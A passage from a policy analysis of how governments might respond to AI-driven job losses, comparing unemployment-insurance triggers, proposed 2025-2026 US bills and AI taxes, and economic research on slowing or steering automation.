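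AI's role in unemployment is hard to prove. Imports leave customs records, but a firm may replace work with software that it also uses for many other things. Another firm that uses no AI may cut staff because a competitor with better AI took its customers. If a graduate was never hired, there is no layoff to investigate. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* cites the narrow eligibility of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) as a reason for Congress to strengthen programs for all workers instead.

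The Century Foundation has proposed certifying automation losses partly from a Labor Department list of affected occupations, which could spare officials from investigating every firm. But a list would wrongly include some workers and wrongly exclude others. Suppose a million people lose their jobs, 200,000 of them because of AI, and the list covers 70 percent of those 200,000 and 20 percent of the other 800,000. The program would admit 140,000 people displaced by AI and 160,000 who were not, and exclude 60,000 whom AI did displace.

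The first argument for a separate program is fairness. Andrew Dunn, writing as a Harvard law student, points to the bargain behind TAA, in which the country gained from lower tariffs and compensated workers who lost their jobs as a result. He suggests states could charge AI companies license fees and use the money for an AI version of TAA. Anyone named in a mass-layoff notice could enter the program automatically.

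Ordinary unemployment insurance (UI) distributes the cost differently. The federal UI tax is at most $42 a year for each worker, so a firm that replaces 100 employees with AI pays up to $4,200 less a year. Its state tax rate may rise because of the layoffs, but the company that sold the AI pays nothing toward the benefits. Ordinary UI also ends long before many displaced workers recover their old pay, while benefits under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) could last much longer.

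These are good arguments about who should pay and how long help should last, but neither requires proof of why someone lost a job. A government could tax AI companies and spend the money on benefits for everyone who loses work. It could also extend help for people who had held a job for several years and were still unemployed after six months. That would reach many workers with lasting losses, whether the cause was AI, trade or a factory fire.

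The European Union has widened eligibility for its European Globalisation Adjustment Fund. When the fund began in 2007, it helped only after at least 1,000 layoffs linked to changes in world trade. The EU later added the financial crisis as a cause and lowered the threshold to 500. Since 2021, the fund has covered major restructuring of almost any kind, including automation, normally after 200 layoffs. It pays 60 to 85 percent of the cost of training and job-search help.

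The fund no longer requires proof of cause, but a national government still has to apply, and the European Parliament and the member states have to approve the money. By 2020 the fund had offered help to roughly 160,000 workers, or about 11,000 a year across the European Union. Its approval process makes it a poor model for urgent income support, though governments can start paying for training themselves and claim the money back.

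A separate program may still be easier to pass, because voters can see whom it helps and who pays. The last expansion of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), under President Obama, was part of a deal to give the president fast-track authority over trade agreements. That deal also made the program fragile, because its supporters needed another one like it to renew TAA.

### Whether legislatures keep to their rules

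The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) puts commitment first among its principles for helping people adjust, ahead of speed. Congress has kept EB for 56 years, but technical changes to its rules weakened the program for decades. Congress changed how the insured unemployment rate is counted and, in the early 1980s, abolished a national trigger that could start EB in every state at once.

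During crises, Congress has usually overridden the rule so that more benefits were paid. It took over the states' share of the cost in 2009 and again in 2020, and it relaxed the look-back in 2010. State governments have been less predictable. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2025) notes that 26 states ended some or all of the pandemic benefits before the federal programs expired in September 2021.

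Other laws can also reduce an automatic payment. The U.S. Department of Labor told states that federal budget rules required a 5.7 percent cut in the federal share of any Extended Benefits (EB) payments in fiscal year 2026. On a weekly benefit of $475, the cut would have been about $14, which the state would have had to cover or deduct from the claimant's payment. No state was paying EB, so nobody lost money, but the same cut would have applied in a severe recession.

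Programs with an expiry date have had the worst interruptions. TAA stopped accepting new groups because Congress did not renew it, and emergency benefits lapsed three times in 2010 while unemployment was above 9 percent. This complicates the advice to give AI measures an expiry date so that governments can reverse them. A safer design is a permanent law under which each round of payments ends when employment recovers, but current recipients still get the weeks they were promised.

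## Proposals that tie AI policy to triggers

Several bills and plans from 2025 and 2026 would set rules for a jobs shock before one happens. None has become law. The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### Longer benefits as unemployment rises

Democrats in both houses introduced the Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act in July 2025. They wrote it with recessions in mind, but its triggers are more detailed than those of any proposal aimed at AI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Senator Bennet's office, a state would offer 13 extra weeks of unemployment insurance (UI) under any of these conditions:

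- The three-month average unemployment rate, in the state or the whole country, is at least 5.5 percent.
- The national three-month average is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level of the past 12 months, which is essentially the Sahm rule.
- The insured unemployment rate is at least 5 percent.

The extra benefits would rise to 26 weeks at 6.5 percent unemployment, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. States would also have to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits, so a person could receive up to 78 weeks in all.

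The bill would fix most of the known faults in Extended Benefits (EB). It has no look-back condition, and it would count people on extended benefits in the insured unemployment rate. People already receiving extra weeks of benefits could finish them even after unemployment in their state fell. The federal government would pay the whole cost, and automatic budget cuts would not apply.

Suppose national unemployment starts at 4.0 percent and rises by 0.2 points a month, as in the earlier comparison of triggers. The first 13 extra weeks of benefits would become available in month 4, and the total would rise to 26 weeks in month 14, 39 in month 19 and 52 in month 24. The program would start early but grow so slowly that someone laid off at the beginning of the rise would use up 26 regular weeks and 13 extra ones by about month 10, four months before any more became available.

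The extra weeks could also end too soon. If unemployment rose from 4 to 5 percent and stayed there, the 0.5-point condition would hold for only about a year, and the 5.5 percent condition would not be met.

The 0.5-point condition would have started extended benefits nationwide in the summer of 2024, though no recession followed. That mistake would have been fairly cheap compared with the $210 billion cost of the checks in Sahm's plan. If a million people had drawn all 13 weeks at the recent average weekly benefit of $475, the benefits would have cost about $6.2 billion.

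The bill also includes a Jobseeker Allowance, which needs no trigger. It would pay $250 a week, usually for 26 weeks, to people who are looking for work and either don't qualify for regular UI or would get less than $250 from it. People who had stopped looking for work would not be eligible. New graduates could claim it even with unemployment at 4 percent, so it would reach the group for which the evidence of an AI effect is strongest.

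PolicySoup's *S. 2312 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the Senate bill as still in committee, and congress.wiki lists no progress on the House version since its introduction. The sponsors wanted the new rules to apply by January 1, 2027.

### Wyden's version for AI

In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released an expanded version, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). The committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) calls it draft legislation, and its text has a blank for the bill number, though some news reports said Wyden had introduced it.

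The draft keeps nearly all the headings of the 2025 bill, including the Jobseeker Allowance, and gives states until 2028 to meet its minimum standards for benefits. Blake reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, and CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) also describes a doubling to 52 weeks. The 2025 bill also provides 52 weeks at 8.5 percent unemployment, but adds them to the 26 regular weeks. If Wyden has kept that schedule, the maximum is 78 weeks rather than the reported 52.

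The main addition is Transition Wages, a program for workers who retrain after AI displaces them. Blake says it would last up to 26 additional weeks and cites a Roll Call report that income support could last up to two years during retraining. Eligibility for this part of the draft depends on why the worker lost the job, so somebody would have to decide whether AI was responsible. But a wrong refusal would do less harm than in a completely separate program, because the worker would still receive ordinary UI.

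A separate Wyden bill would raise money for workers by putting an excise tax on data center operators and ending several of their tax breaks, including one that lets them deduct equipment costs early. Congress could pass the benefits without the tax and borrow to pay for them, which would be reasonable if the shock were temporary but not if it lasted.

Blake noted in October that the draft faced long odds, since Republicans controlled the Finance Committee.

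### Taxes that respond to job losses

Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would make AI companies pay for public jobs. Casar introduced it with two other House Democrats on August 6, 2026, and it went to two House committees.

A company would owe a percentage of the value of the tokens it sells (the small units of text that AI models process) or a percentage of its revenue from AI services, whichever is larger. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists starting rates of 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on revenue when unemployment is 5 percent or less. Both rates rise with unemployment.

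Some firms run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), Rep. Casar's office says such a firm would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs.

The money would fund a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits and others to hire people to do work such as building housing and caring for children. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the jobs would be full-time, with health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. PRIA says the indicator is U-4, an official unemployment rate that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none, so it would include some job losses that the ordinary rate leaves out.

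The program would start small. At 3 percent, $200 billion of AI revenue would yield $6 billion a year. If each job cost $60,000, the money would pay for 100,000 jobs in a country that now has 6.9 million unemployed people.

*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes a tax that stays at zero unless job losses reach a level not seen since the Great Depression. It builds on a 2021 idea from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who suggested taxing companies' shares because firms can manipulate their reported profits. Altman would have started with a small tax right away, but Mills thinks politicians would find it easier to pass one that takes effect only in a crisis.

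Mills's trigger is a job disruption index:

$$J = (100 - E) + (U_6 - U_3) + 2(\pi - g)\frac{E}{100}$$

*E* is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. *U*₃ is the ordinary unemployment rate, and *U*₆ is a broader rate that includes people who want full-time work but can find only part-time work. The last term compares inflation, π, with wage growth, *g*, so the index rises when prices rise faster than wages. Mills sets the normal level at 22 and estimates that the index peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis.

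The tax would begin after the index had stayed above 37 for six months and end when it fell to a lower level, such as 33. Each quarter, companies would hand over shares or cash worth 0.01 percent of their value for every point the index was above 22, up to a maximum of 0.49 percent. At 37 points, the quarterly rate would be 0.15 percent. If all companies were worth $96 trillion, as Mills assumes for 2032, this rate would raise $576 billion a year. Mills would give 60 percent of the revenue to households, or about $107 a month for each of 270 million adults.

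Mills's model produces a much larger payment of $13,630 a year by 2050. The model assumes that 70 percent of working-age adults will have no job by then and that the total value of companies will grow by 7 percent a year throughout. At 4 percent growth, the payment would be about half as large.

### Proposals with missing parts

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed "adaptive safety nets" in a list of ideas it describes as early and exploratory. The proposal doesn't specify which indicator would trigger support, or at what level. Before creating any automatic support, the government would make sure that existing programs such as unemployment insurance and food assistance work at scale.

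Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported in February that Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill to start an "automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters. Regulators and grant programs would then have to give priority to employment. On the path used above, the trigger would fire around month 13, with unemployment already at 6.6 percent. The plan has a clear threshold, but its response is vague and promises no particular payment, so the trigger could fire without anyone receiving money.

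The table compares the five more developed or prominent proposals.

| | 2025 UI bill | Wyden's 2026 draft | Casar's bill | Mills's equity tax | OpenAI's safety nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Total and insured unemployment rates | Unemployment rate | U-4 unemployment, according to PRIA | Index of employment, underemployment and wages | "AI-driven disruption" |
| Threshold | 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5%, or a national rise of 0.5 points | 8.5% for 52 weeks, as reported | Rates rise above 5% | Above 37 for six months | None given |
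| Area | State and national | State, with national triggers if it follows the 2025 bill | National | National | None given |
| Action | 13 to 52 extra weeks of UI | Longer UI; separate support for retraining | Higher AI tax and more public jobs | Tax on company shares; cash for households and government | More cash, training and wage insurance |
| Stopping rule | Ends when no condition holds; recipients finish their weeks | Includes a transition for unused weeks | Rates fall as unemployment falls; the basic tax continues | Ends at about 33 | None given |
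| Funding | Federal government | Federal government; a separate bill would tax data centers | The AI tax | The equity tax | Separate idea for taxing capital and gains from AI |
| Who decides | Formula in the law | Formula in the law | Formula, with Treasury power to suspend the tax | Formula; an independent commission runs the fund | None given |
| Status | In committee since July 2025 | Draft | In committee since August 2026 | Advocacy plan | Company proposal |

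### Triggered and self-scaling measures

A triggered measure changes when an indicator crosses a threshold. One example is adding 13 weeks of unemployment insurance (UI) benefits when the unemployment rate reaches 5.5 percent. A self-scaling measure needs no threshold because its size depends directly on what it pays for or taxes. Ordinary UI is self-scaling. If five times as many people qualify, it pays out about five times as much, and no official has to declare an emergency.

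A tax on AI use is self-scaling too. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports Casar's bill, argues that the tax will raise little revenue if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. If she is right, the tax would do little harm in a future where AI replaces few jobs.

Booth's argument works if AI has little effect because few people use it. But if AI spreads quickly and mostly makes workers more productive rather than replacing them, as AI enthusiasts expect, the tax will raise a lot of money for a jobs program that few people need.

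The tax could also raise too little in a severe shock, because it depends on the price of AI as well as the amount of work AI does. If AI did five times as much work and each token cost a tenth as much, the total value of the tokens would fall by half. Mills similarly argues against taxing only AI companies, because most of the profit may go to the businesses that use AI if intelligence becomes almost free.

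Casar's bill is a hybrid. Its revenue is

$$R = \tau(u) \times B$$

where *B* is the value of AI sold and τ(*u*) is a tax rate that rises with unemployment. The amount of AI sold makes it self-scaling, and unemployment then changes the rate.

The next table compares this with a flat tax and with the 2025 UI bill. In the table's illustrative version, Casar's revenue tax starts at 3 percent and rises by one percentage point for each point of unemployment above 5 percent. The bill has its own formula.

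| Future | AI revenue | Unemployment | Flat 3% AI tax | AI tax that rises with unemployment | Extra weeks of UI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI little used, normal economy | $100 billion | 4% | $3 billion | $3 billion | 0 |
| AI little used, ordinary recession | $100 billion | 8% | $3 billion | $6 billion | 39 |
| AI widely used, plenty of jobs | $1 trillion | 4% | $30 billion | $30 billion | 0 |
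| AI widely used, ordinary recession | $1 trillion | 8% | $30 billion | $60 billion | 39 |
| AI widely used, severe job losses from AI | $1 trillion | 12% | $30 billion | $100 billion | 52 |

The flat tax raises the same amount whether AI causes severe job losses or none. The rising rate fixes this, but it responds the same way to an AI shock as to any other recession.

### When AI did not cause the recession

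The unemployment insurance triggers don't depend on why people lost their jobs, so an ordinary recession would set them off just as an AI shock would. That is an advantage, since people need help whatever put them out of work.

Casar's rising tax rate is harder to defend. If an oil shock put millions of people out of work, AI companies would owe more even though they had not caused it. In the table, the extra burden is $3 billion when AI is little used and $30 billion when it is widely used.

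Casar's office says the rate rises "so the program can grow if the need for jobs grows". On this view, the rate depends on need rather than blame. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator adds that the most direct response to mass unemployment is mass employment, as in the 1930s.

These are good reasons to expand public jobs in any recession, but not to make one industry pay for it. The best additional argument for the tax is that the alternative would require officials to estimate how much unemployment AI had caused, which nobody can do reliably.

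AI's customers might also end up paying part of the tax. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, one commentator is open to a tax on tokens, while another argues that an AI excise tax would hurt innovation and that consumers would bear it. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his firm would accept a 10 percent tax on AI tokens, five times Casar's starting rate.

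The rising rate is a fault in the bill, but Congress could fix it by separating the tax from the spending. AI companies could pay a flat rate every year, and the jobs program could save part of the money and spend more when unemployment rose. If AI revenue were $1 trillion, saving a fifth of the flat tax for five years would build up $30 billion. That would pay for as much extra hiring in one year of recession as the higher rate in the table would. A longer recession would use up the reserve, and legislators might be tempted to spend it before a recession began.

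Saving in advance would also allow a faster response. PRIA describes an annual tax and competitive grants, so money from a higher rate could take a year or more to create jobs. One advantage of the bill, though, is that its agency would already be operating at a small scale when a shock arrived.

Mills designed his tax to stay off in ordinary recessions, but a deep recession combined with high inflation could start it even if AI played no part. The index reached 35 after 2008, two points below the threshold. If inflation had then been 1.5 percentage points higher, with the same wage growth, the index would have reached about 37.2.

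The index could also miss a severe AI shock. In the extreme 2030 scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent. If prime-age workers fared the same as everyone else, their employment rate would fall from about 80 to 73 percent. If the two unemployment rates were also 7 points apart and wages kept up with prices, the index would be about 34. The tax would still be off, so households would receive nothing from it.

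### Who controls the threshold

Congress can change a threshold written into law, but only in public. If a proposal leaves the threshold to be set later, whoever sets it can pick a level that unemployment will probably never reach. For example, US unemployment has not reached 15 percent in any month since the modern monthly series began in 1948, though that threshold might sound like a sensible definition of a crisis.

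The main weakness of OpenAI's proposal is that it doesn't specify a threshold for triggering the adaptive safety nets, so supporting it doesn't yet commit anyone to paying anything. A company could endorse the idea today and lobby for a 15 percent threshold in 2028 without contradicting itself. OpenAI may have no such plan, and a list of early ideas need not contain every detail.

If a trigger requires "AI-driven disruption," officials who wanted to avoid paying could attribute most unemployment to interest rates or trade, even if the rate reached 10 percent. A trigger based on unemployment alone would leave them much less room to do this.

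Casar's bill has specific starting rates, but according to PRIA, it would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Mass unemployment could easily count as one. A president who opposed the tax might then be able to stop it just when it was meant to rise. Congress could prevent this by excluding unemployment from the permitted reasons, or by requiring its approval for any suspension longer than 90 days.

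Mills proposes that an independent commission, modeled on the Federal Reserve, manage the money. To guard against political interference with federal statistics, Mills suggests checking them against other public and private data. The plan also says the final index may be more complex than the published one, so a lot would depend on who wrote it. For example, Mills gives the wage term double weight. With employment at 75 percent and prices rising 3 points faster than wages, that term adds 4.5 points to the index, compared with about 2.3 at single weight. That difference could be enough to keep the tax from taking effect.

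### What a complete proposal would specify

A complete proposal would include all the parts of a trigger described earlier, from the indicator to the rule for ending the program, along with instructions for missing or revised data. It would also need to settle some practical matters that most of these proposals leave open:

- **Money.** The proposal should name a source of revenue that would still work in the future it is meant for.
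- **Certification.** A named body should announce when the trigger has fired, with a deadline and no power to delay for political reasons.
- **Readiness.** Agencies should have to show, by a fixed date, that they can make the payments.
- **The next step.** The law should state what happens to people who are still out of work when the help ends.

The 2025 UI bill comes closest, since it specifies its indicators, thresholds, areas and payments, and protects people who are already receiving benefits when the program turns off. It can respond both to a sudden rise in unemployment and to persistently high unemployment. With the Jobseeker Allowance, it would also help some people whom no unemployment trigger would detect.

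Senator Bennet's proposal still lacks a dedicated source of money. According to his office's summary, the federal government would pay the whole cost of extended benefits, but the summary lists no new tax to cover it. Congress could add Wyden's data center tax or a flat version of Casar's AI tax. It could also add a trigger based on the share of claimants who use up their benefits.

A lasting fall in the demand for labor would be harder to address. Even at the highest level of unemployment in the bill, benefits would run out after 78 weeks. Some people might then qualify for the Jobseeker Allowance, which pays about half as much as the average UI benefit and is also time-limited. Of the five proposals, only Mills's plan includes a permanent income payment for such a fall, but its threshold is so high that many people could run out of benefits long before the payments began.

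## Policies that change how fast AI displaces workers

Longer benefits and income payments help people who have already lost work, but they do little to change how many people lose it. Critics could make the same complaint about planning for several futures. It treats AI's effect on jobs as something a government can prepare for but not change, although taxes, workplace rules and firms' decisions all help determine it. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek rejects this view as "technological fatalism".

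An insurer whose claims staff become twice as productive could dismiss half of them, or keep them all and settle claims faster. Wage taxes, union agreements and the price of AI can all affect its choice.

The most serious objection to the approach is that preventing job losses could be worth more than preparing for them. The objection is limited because no single government controls how quickly AI's abilities improve worldwide, so some uncertainty would remain no matter how well a country influenced its own employers.

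### What a regret table leaves out

Regret takes no account of how likely each future is, so it cannot show the benefit of making a bad one less likely. Expected loss can. In the illustrative loss table, suppose the chances of a mild, temporary and lasting shock are 80, 10 and 10 percent. A government that has prepared then expects to lose $78 billion. If it can move five percentage points of probability from the lasting shock to the mild one, its expected loss falls to $54 billion. The gain is the probability moved times the difference between the two losses:

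$$0.05 \times (500 - 20) = 24$$

The same shift is worth different amounts under different policies.

| Policy already in place | Loss in lasting shock minus loss in mild one | Value of moving five points |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $900 billion | $45 billion |
| Prepare | $480 billion | $24 billion |
| Full program | −$200 billion | −$10 billion |

The last figure is negative because the full program wastes more in the mild future than it fails to prevent in the lasting future. Protecting workers and preventing displacement are therefore partial substitutes, so prevention is worth most to a country with weak protection.

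These values leave out the cost of the policy itself. For a prepared government, a policy that costs $10 billion breaks even if it shifts the odds by only about two percentage points. But a rule that lowered output by 0.1 percent for five years in a $30 trillion economy would cost $150 billion, and it would have to shift the odds by 31 points. Nobody has measured how far any real policy would shift them.

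Analysts can fix the table by defining each future only by things the government cannot affect, such as how fast AI improves, and treating job losses as an outcome of both the future and the policy. In robust decision making, a tax on automation would be a policy lever, and employers' response to it would be one of the uncertainties.

### The economic case for a slower transition

Automation usually makes a country richer, so economists who want to slow it have to explain what goes wrong when firms set the pace. Lehr and Restrepo (2024) assume in *Optimal Gradualism* that firms automate efficiently and everyone gains in the long run. The problem is that workers cannot insure themselves against the automation of their occupation, and they take years to move to another one.

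In their model, workers in an automated occupation compete directly with machines. If a machine does a unit of work at cost 1/*A* and the government taxes its use at rate τ, those workers earn

$$w = \frac{1+\tau}{A}$$

A 10 percent tax raises workers' wages by 10 percent while they look for other jobs. As they leave, the tax helps fewer workers, so the government phases it out.

Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to the automation of routine US jobs since 1985. Only 2.7 percent of workers left those jobs each year, so about three-quarters would still have been in them after a decade. The best tax on automation was 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, and even with the fastest phase-out it was 1 percent in 2020. Automation reduced the affected workers' welfare by 1 to 3 percent without the tax, but with it they lost nothing or gained up to 1 percent.

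A small tax does little damage because it deters only the automation that saves the least. Suppose firms could use AI for a million tasks, with savings spread evenly from $0 to $100 per task. A $5 tax on each task stops 50,000 uses that would have saved $2.50 on average, so the country loses $125,000. If slower technical progress made AI cost $5 more per task instead, firms would also lose $5 on each of the other 950,000 tasks, and the total loss would be almost $4.9 million. The tax also takes $5 per task from those firms, but the government can give that money back to people.

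Taxing the use of AI is very different from slowing AI research. Lehr and Restrepo prove that, in their model, faster progress always raises welfare when the best tax is in place. In their study of routine jobs, slower progress did not raise welfare even without a tax.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, identify a market failure that would justify a tax on automation even if the government did not care about inequality. Displaced workers expect to earn more once they find new work, so they would like to borrow until then, but lenders often refuse. Suppose automation costs a worker $100 this year and brings $120 next year. That looks like a good trade at an interest rate of 4 percent, but it may be a bad one for a worker who is behind on rent and cannot borrow. Firms use the market interest rate and ignore this difference, so they automate too quickly.

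In their simulation of the US economy, the best policy lengthens the half-life of automation, the time automation takes to get halfway to its final level, from 16 to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It raises the welfare of workers in automated occupations by the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent, but the overall effect is a gain of 0.20 percent. Wage supplements that helped the affected workers as much would cost about $20,000 per worker.

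The size of the benefit is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2022), put it at 4 percent, twenty times the published figure.

### Steering AI toward work that needs people

Policies can slow automation, which changes when jobs disappear, or steer it by influencing the kinds of AI that firms develop and use. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021), an earlier draft of the main paper on steering, contrasts navigation systems, which let people with little local knowledge work as drivers, with autonomous vehicles, which may replace drivers.

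In their basic model, markets choose the technology that produces the most output. A government that could move money freely between people would choose the same technology and share the proceeds. But the government in the model cannot make transfers, so it can help poorer workers only by steering innovation toward technology that raises demand for their labor. It taxes innovations that lower the earnings of people who most need money and subsidizes innovations that raise those earnings. The right tax depends on how strongly an innovation affects each group's pay, so there is no single recommended rate.

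Firms can also choose a less efficient technology because it makes workers easier to replace, which weakens the workers' bargaining position. A government that cared enough about workers would prefer the more efficient technology.

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) adds that steering is worth more when safety nets are inefficient, which agrees with the pattern in the loss table. As technology lowers the value of labor, the benefits of steering rise up to a threshold. Past that threshold, they decline and the best policy relies more on redistribution.

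This evidence suggests that a slower transition could plausibly turn a sharp temporary shock into a mild one, which is a weaker claim than the $24 billion calculation requires. For a government that has prepared, shifting five percentage points of probability from the sharp shock to the mild one is worth only $5 billion. There is much less evidence that a tax or rule could prevent a lasting shock, and Lehr and Restrepo's temporary taxes make sense because workers eventually find other work.

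### When each layoff hurts other firms

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms can automate so much that even their owners lose, because the workers a firm displaces spend less and other companies lose most of those sales.

In an industry of ten firms where AI can do a $60,000 job for $18,000, each replacement saves a firm $42,000. Under the paper's illustrative assumptions, it also reduces spending on the industry's products by $21,000, but the firm itself loses only $2,100 of those sales. All ten firms would earn more if they all automated less, but each earns more by automating, regardless of what the others do, so a voluntary agreement would not hold. The firms automate nearly twice as much as would maximize their joint profits.

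A tax of $18,900 for each job replaced would correct firms' incentive to automate, because it equals the sales that a firm's rivals lose when it replaces a worker. A universal basic income would not, since the payment is the same whether or not a firm automates. Wage insurance would help somewhat by replacing part of the spending lost when workers are displaced.

The argument is strongest for a single industry. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem persists when they relax this assumption, but money spent elsewhere would still support jobs in other industries. Their tax is an example, not an estimate of the right rate for AI.

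### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for AI and work into four groups.

| Group | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of jobs without discouraging AI in general | Rules requiring human judgment; assessments before a firm automates |
| Steers | Influence what employers and workers choose | Government purchasing that favors AI designed to help workers; recruitment into nursing and building trades |
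| Buffers | Reduce the harm from lost work | Unemployment insurance; retraining |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or who owns the gains | A shorter work week; public wealth funds |

Most adaptive plans for AI and jobs consist of buffers, with a few shifts for the worst case. Brakes and steers are the policies meant to change how many jobs AI displaces.

Some US states have already passed laws that could slow displacement. In 2025 Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college faculty and mental health professionals. A 2024 California law requires human judgment in sensitive decisions, such as those about health insurance benefits, and several other states have followed. These laws mostly aim to protect the public. They would barely affect total employment because, as Brookings points out, relatively few people make the decisions they cover.

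Changing existing taxes could have a much broader effect. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that the US taxes labor too heavily compared with capital, so firms automate even where machines are little better than people. They estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best one would raise employment by 4.02 percent, and that more modest reforms would raise it by 1.14 to 1.96 percent.

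If those estimates are right, reform would help even if AI changed little, so it is a better candidate for early action than a new measure to slow displacement. But Watson's paper for the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, argues that higher taxes on investment can leave workers with less equipment, which lowers their productivity and pay. Cutting payroll taxes would avoid that problem, though the government would have to replace the revenue.

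Anthropic supports government rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement once disruption reaches its second tier, at about 10 percent unemployment. It wants them to apply to all firms, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model supports applying them to every firm.

The timing is less convincing, because in both models with an estimated tax, the government begins taxing automation as soon as the transition starts. On the path used earlier to compare triggers, unemployment takes two and a half years to reach 10 percent, and by then about 10 million more Americans are out of work.

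### The case against brakes

Policies that slow displacement reduce output. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, AI raises GDP by 8.3 percent by 2030. A policy that prevented even a tenth of that gain would cost about $250 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

A government could instead let AI spread, then share the proceeds. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows that when AI raises total output, transfers can leave every group of workers better off. If some workers gain $100 billion and others lose $40 billion, transferring $50 billion from the first group to the second puts both ahead. This assumes that taxes do not change how much people work.

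Lehr and Restrepo agree that payments to the affected workers would be better than a tax on technology, but doubt that governments can identify those workers. They cite an estimate that Trade Adjustment Assistance payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar of pay lost to trade. Broader benefits don't require governments to identify the affected workers, but they cost more. A country that could sustain generous broad benefits would have a much weaker case for slowing displacement.

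Foreign competition also limits policies that slow displacement. If the United States taxed AI in call centers, companies could buy the same service from abroad, and the American jobs would disappear anyway. Uniform national rules work better for services that people have to receive locally, such as nursing. For work that can easily be done abroad, slowing displacement would require similar rules in other countries or a matching tax on imported services.

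The hardest practical problem is knowing which uses of AI displace workers. Suppose an AI assistant doubles what each translator can produce. If cheaper translation leads customers to order 50 percent more, the industry needs 25 percent fewer translators, but if they order three times as much, it needs 50 percent more. The software is identical in both cases, so a regulator would have to predict demand. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when machines and labor complement each other, improving the machines can raise wages more than improving workers' productivity. A rule favoring AI that "helps workers" could therefore backfire, and firms would claim that all their products qualify.

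A tax on all AI use, like the token tax in Casar's bill, doesn't require that judgment, but it also penalizes uses that create jobs. It may not slow displacement much. If AI can do $30 of work for $10, a 10 percent tax raises the cost to $11, and the employer still automates. If the price of AI halves every year, the price with the tax falls below the original price in less than two months.

Policies that slow displacement can also stay in place after they are no longer needed. If AI therapy became safe and cheap, Illinois's ban on it would leave patients worse off, but therapists would have strong reason to defend it. Even the temporary taxes in the economic models last 25 years or more, so legislators would have to keep lowering them on schedule through a dozen congressional elections.

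### Making a brake temporary

A government can usually remove a tax faster than employers can rebuild a department they have closed. This gives policies that slow displacement some option value, provided the government uses the delay to learn or prepare, but the output lost during the delay cannot be recovered.

The law could schedule the tax to fall every year unless legislators voted to keep it. It could also start the tax with a trigger, but employers would anticipate it. If a tax on installing AI began at 10 percent unemployment, a firm would have good reason to automate at 9 percent. Taxing continued use instead would remove most of that incentive, because firms that automated early would still have to pay.

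A policy to slow displacement would need a trigger that responds to how fast workers are losing jobs. Dismissals and falling employment in occupations exposed to AI would be better signals than unemployment, which can stay high long after layoffs slow down. By then, the policy would do little for people who had already lost their jobs. Because both signals are noisy, they could justify a small, short-lived tax more easily than a ban on replacing staff.

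### What parliaments have been asking for

Legislators have talked far more about speeding up AI adoption than about slowing it. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find 5,317 speeches about AI and work, and to classify the responses that speakers proposed.

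| Response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Enabling AI and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, including unemployment insurance and basic income | 2.3% |

The second group includes limits on workplace surveillance and a greater say for workers, so support for slowing automation is lower than 21.8 percent. The figure also comes from speeches, not votes, and the speeches predate Anthropic's framework and Casar's bill. Still, legislators do treat AI as something policy can influence. Many want subsidies and infrastructure that would bring it into workplaces sooner, and those policies also change the odds of a job shock.

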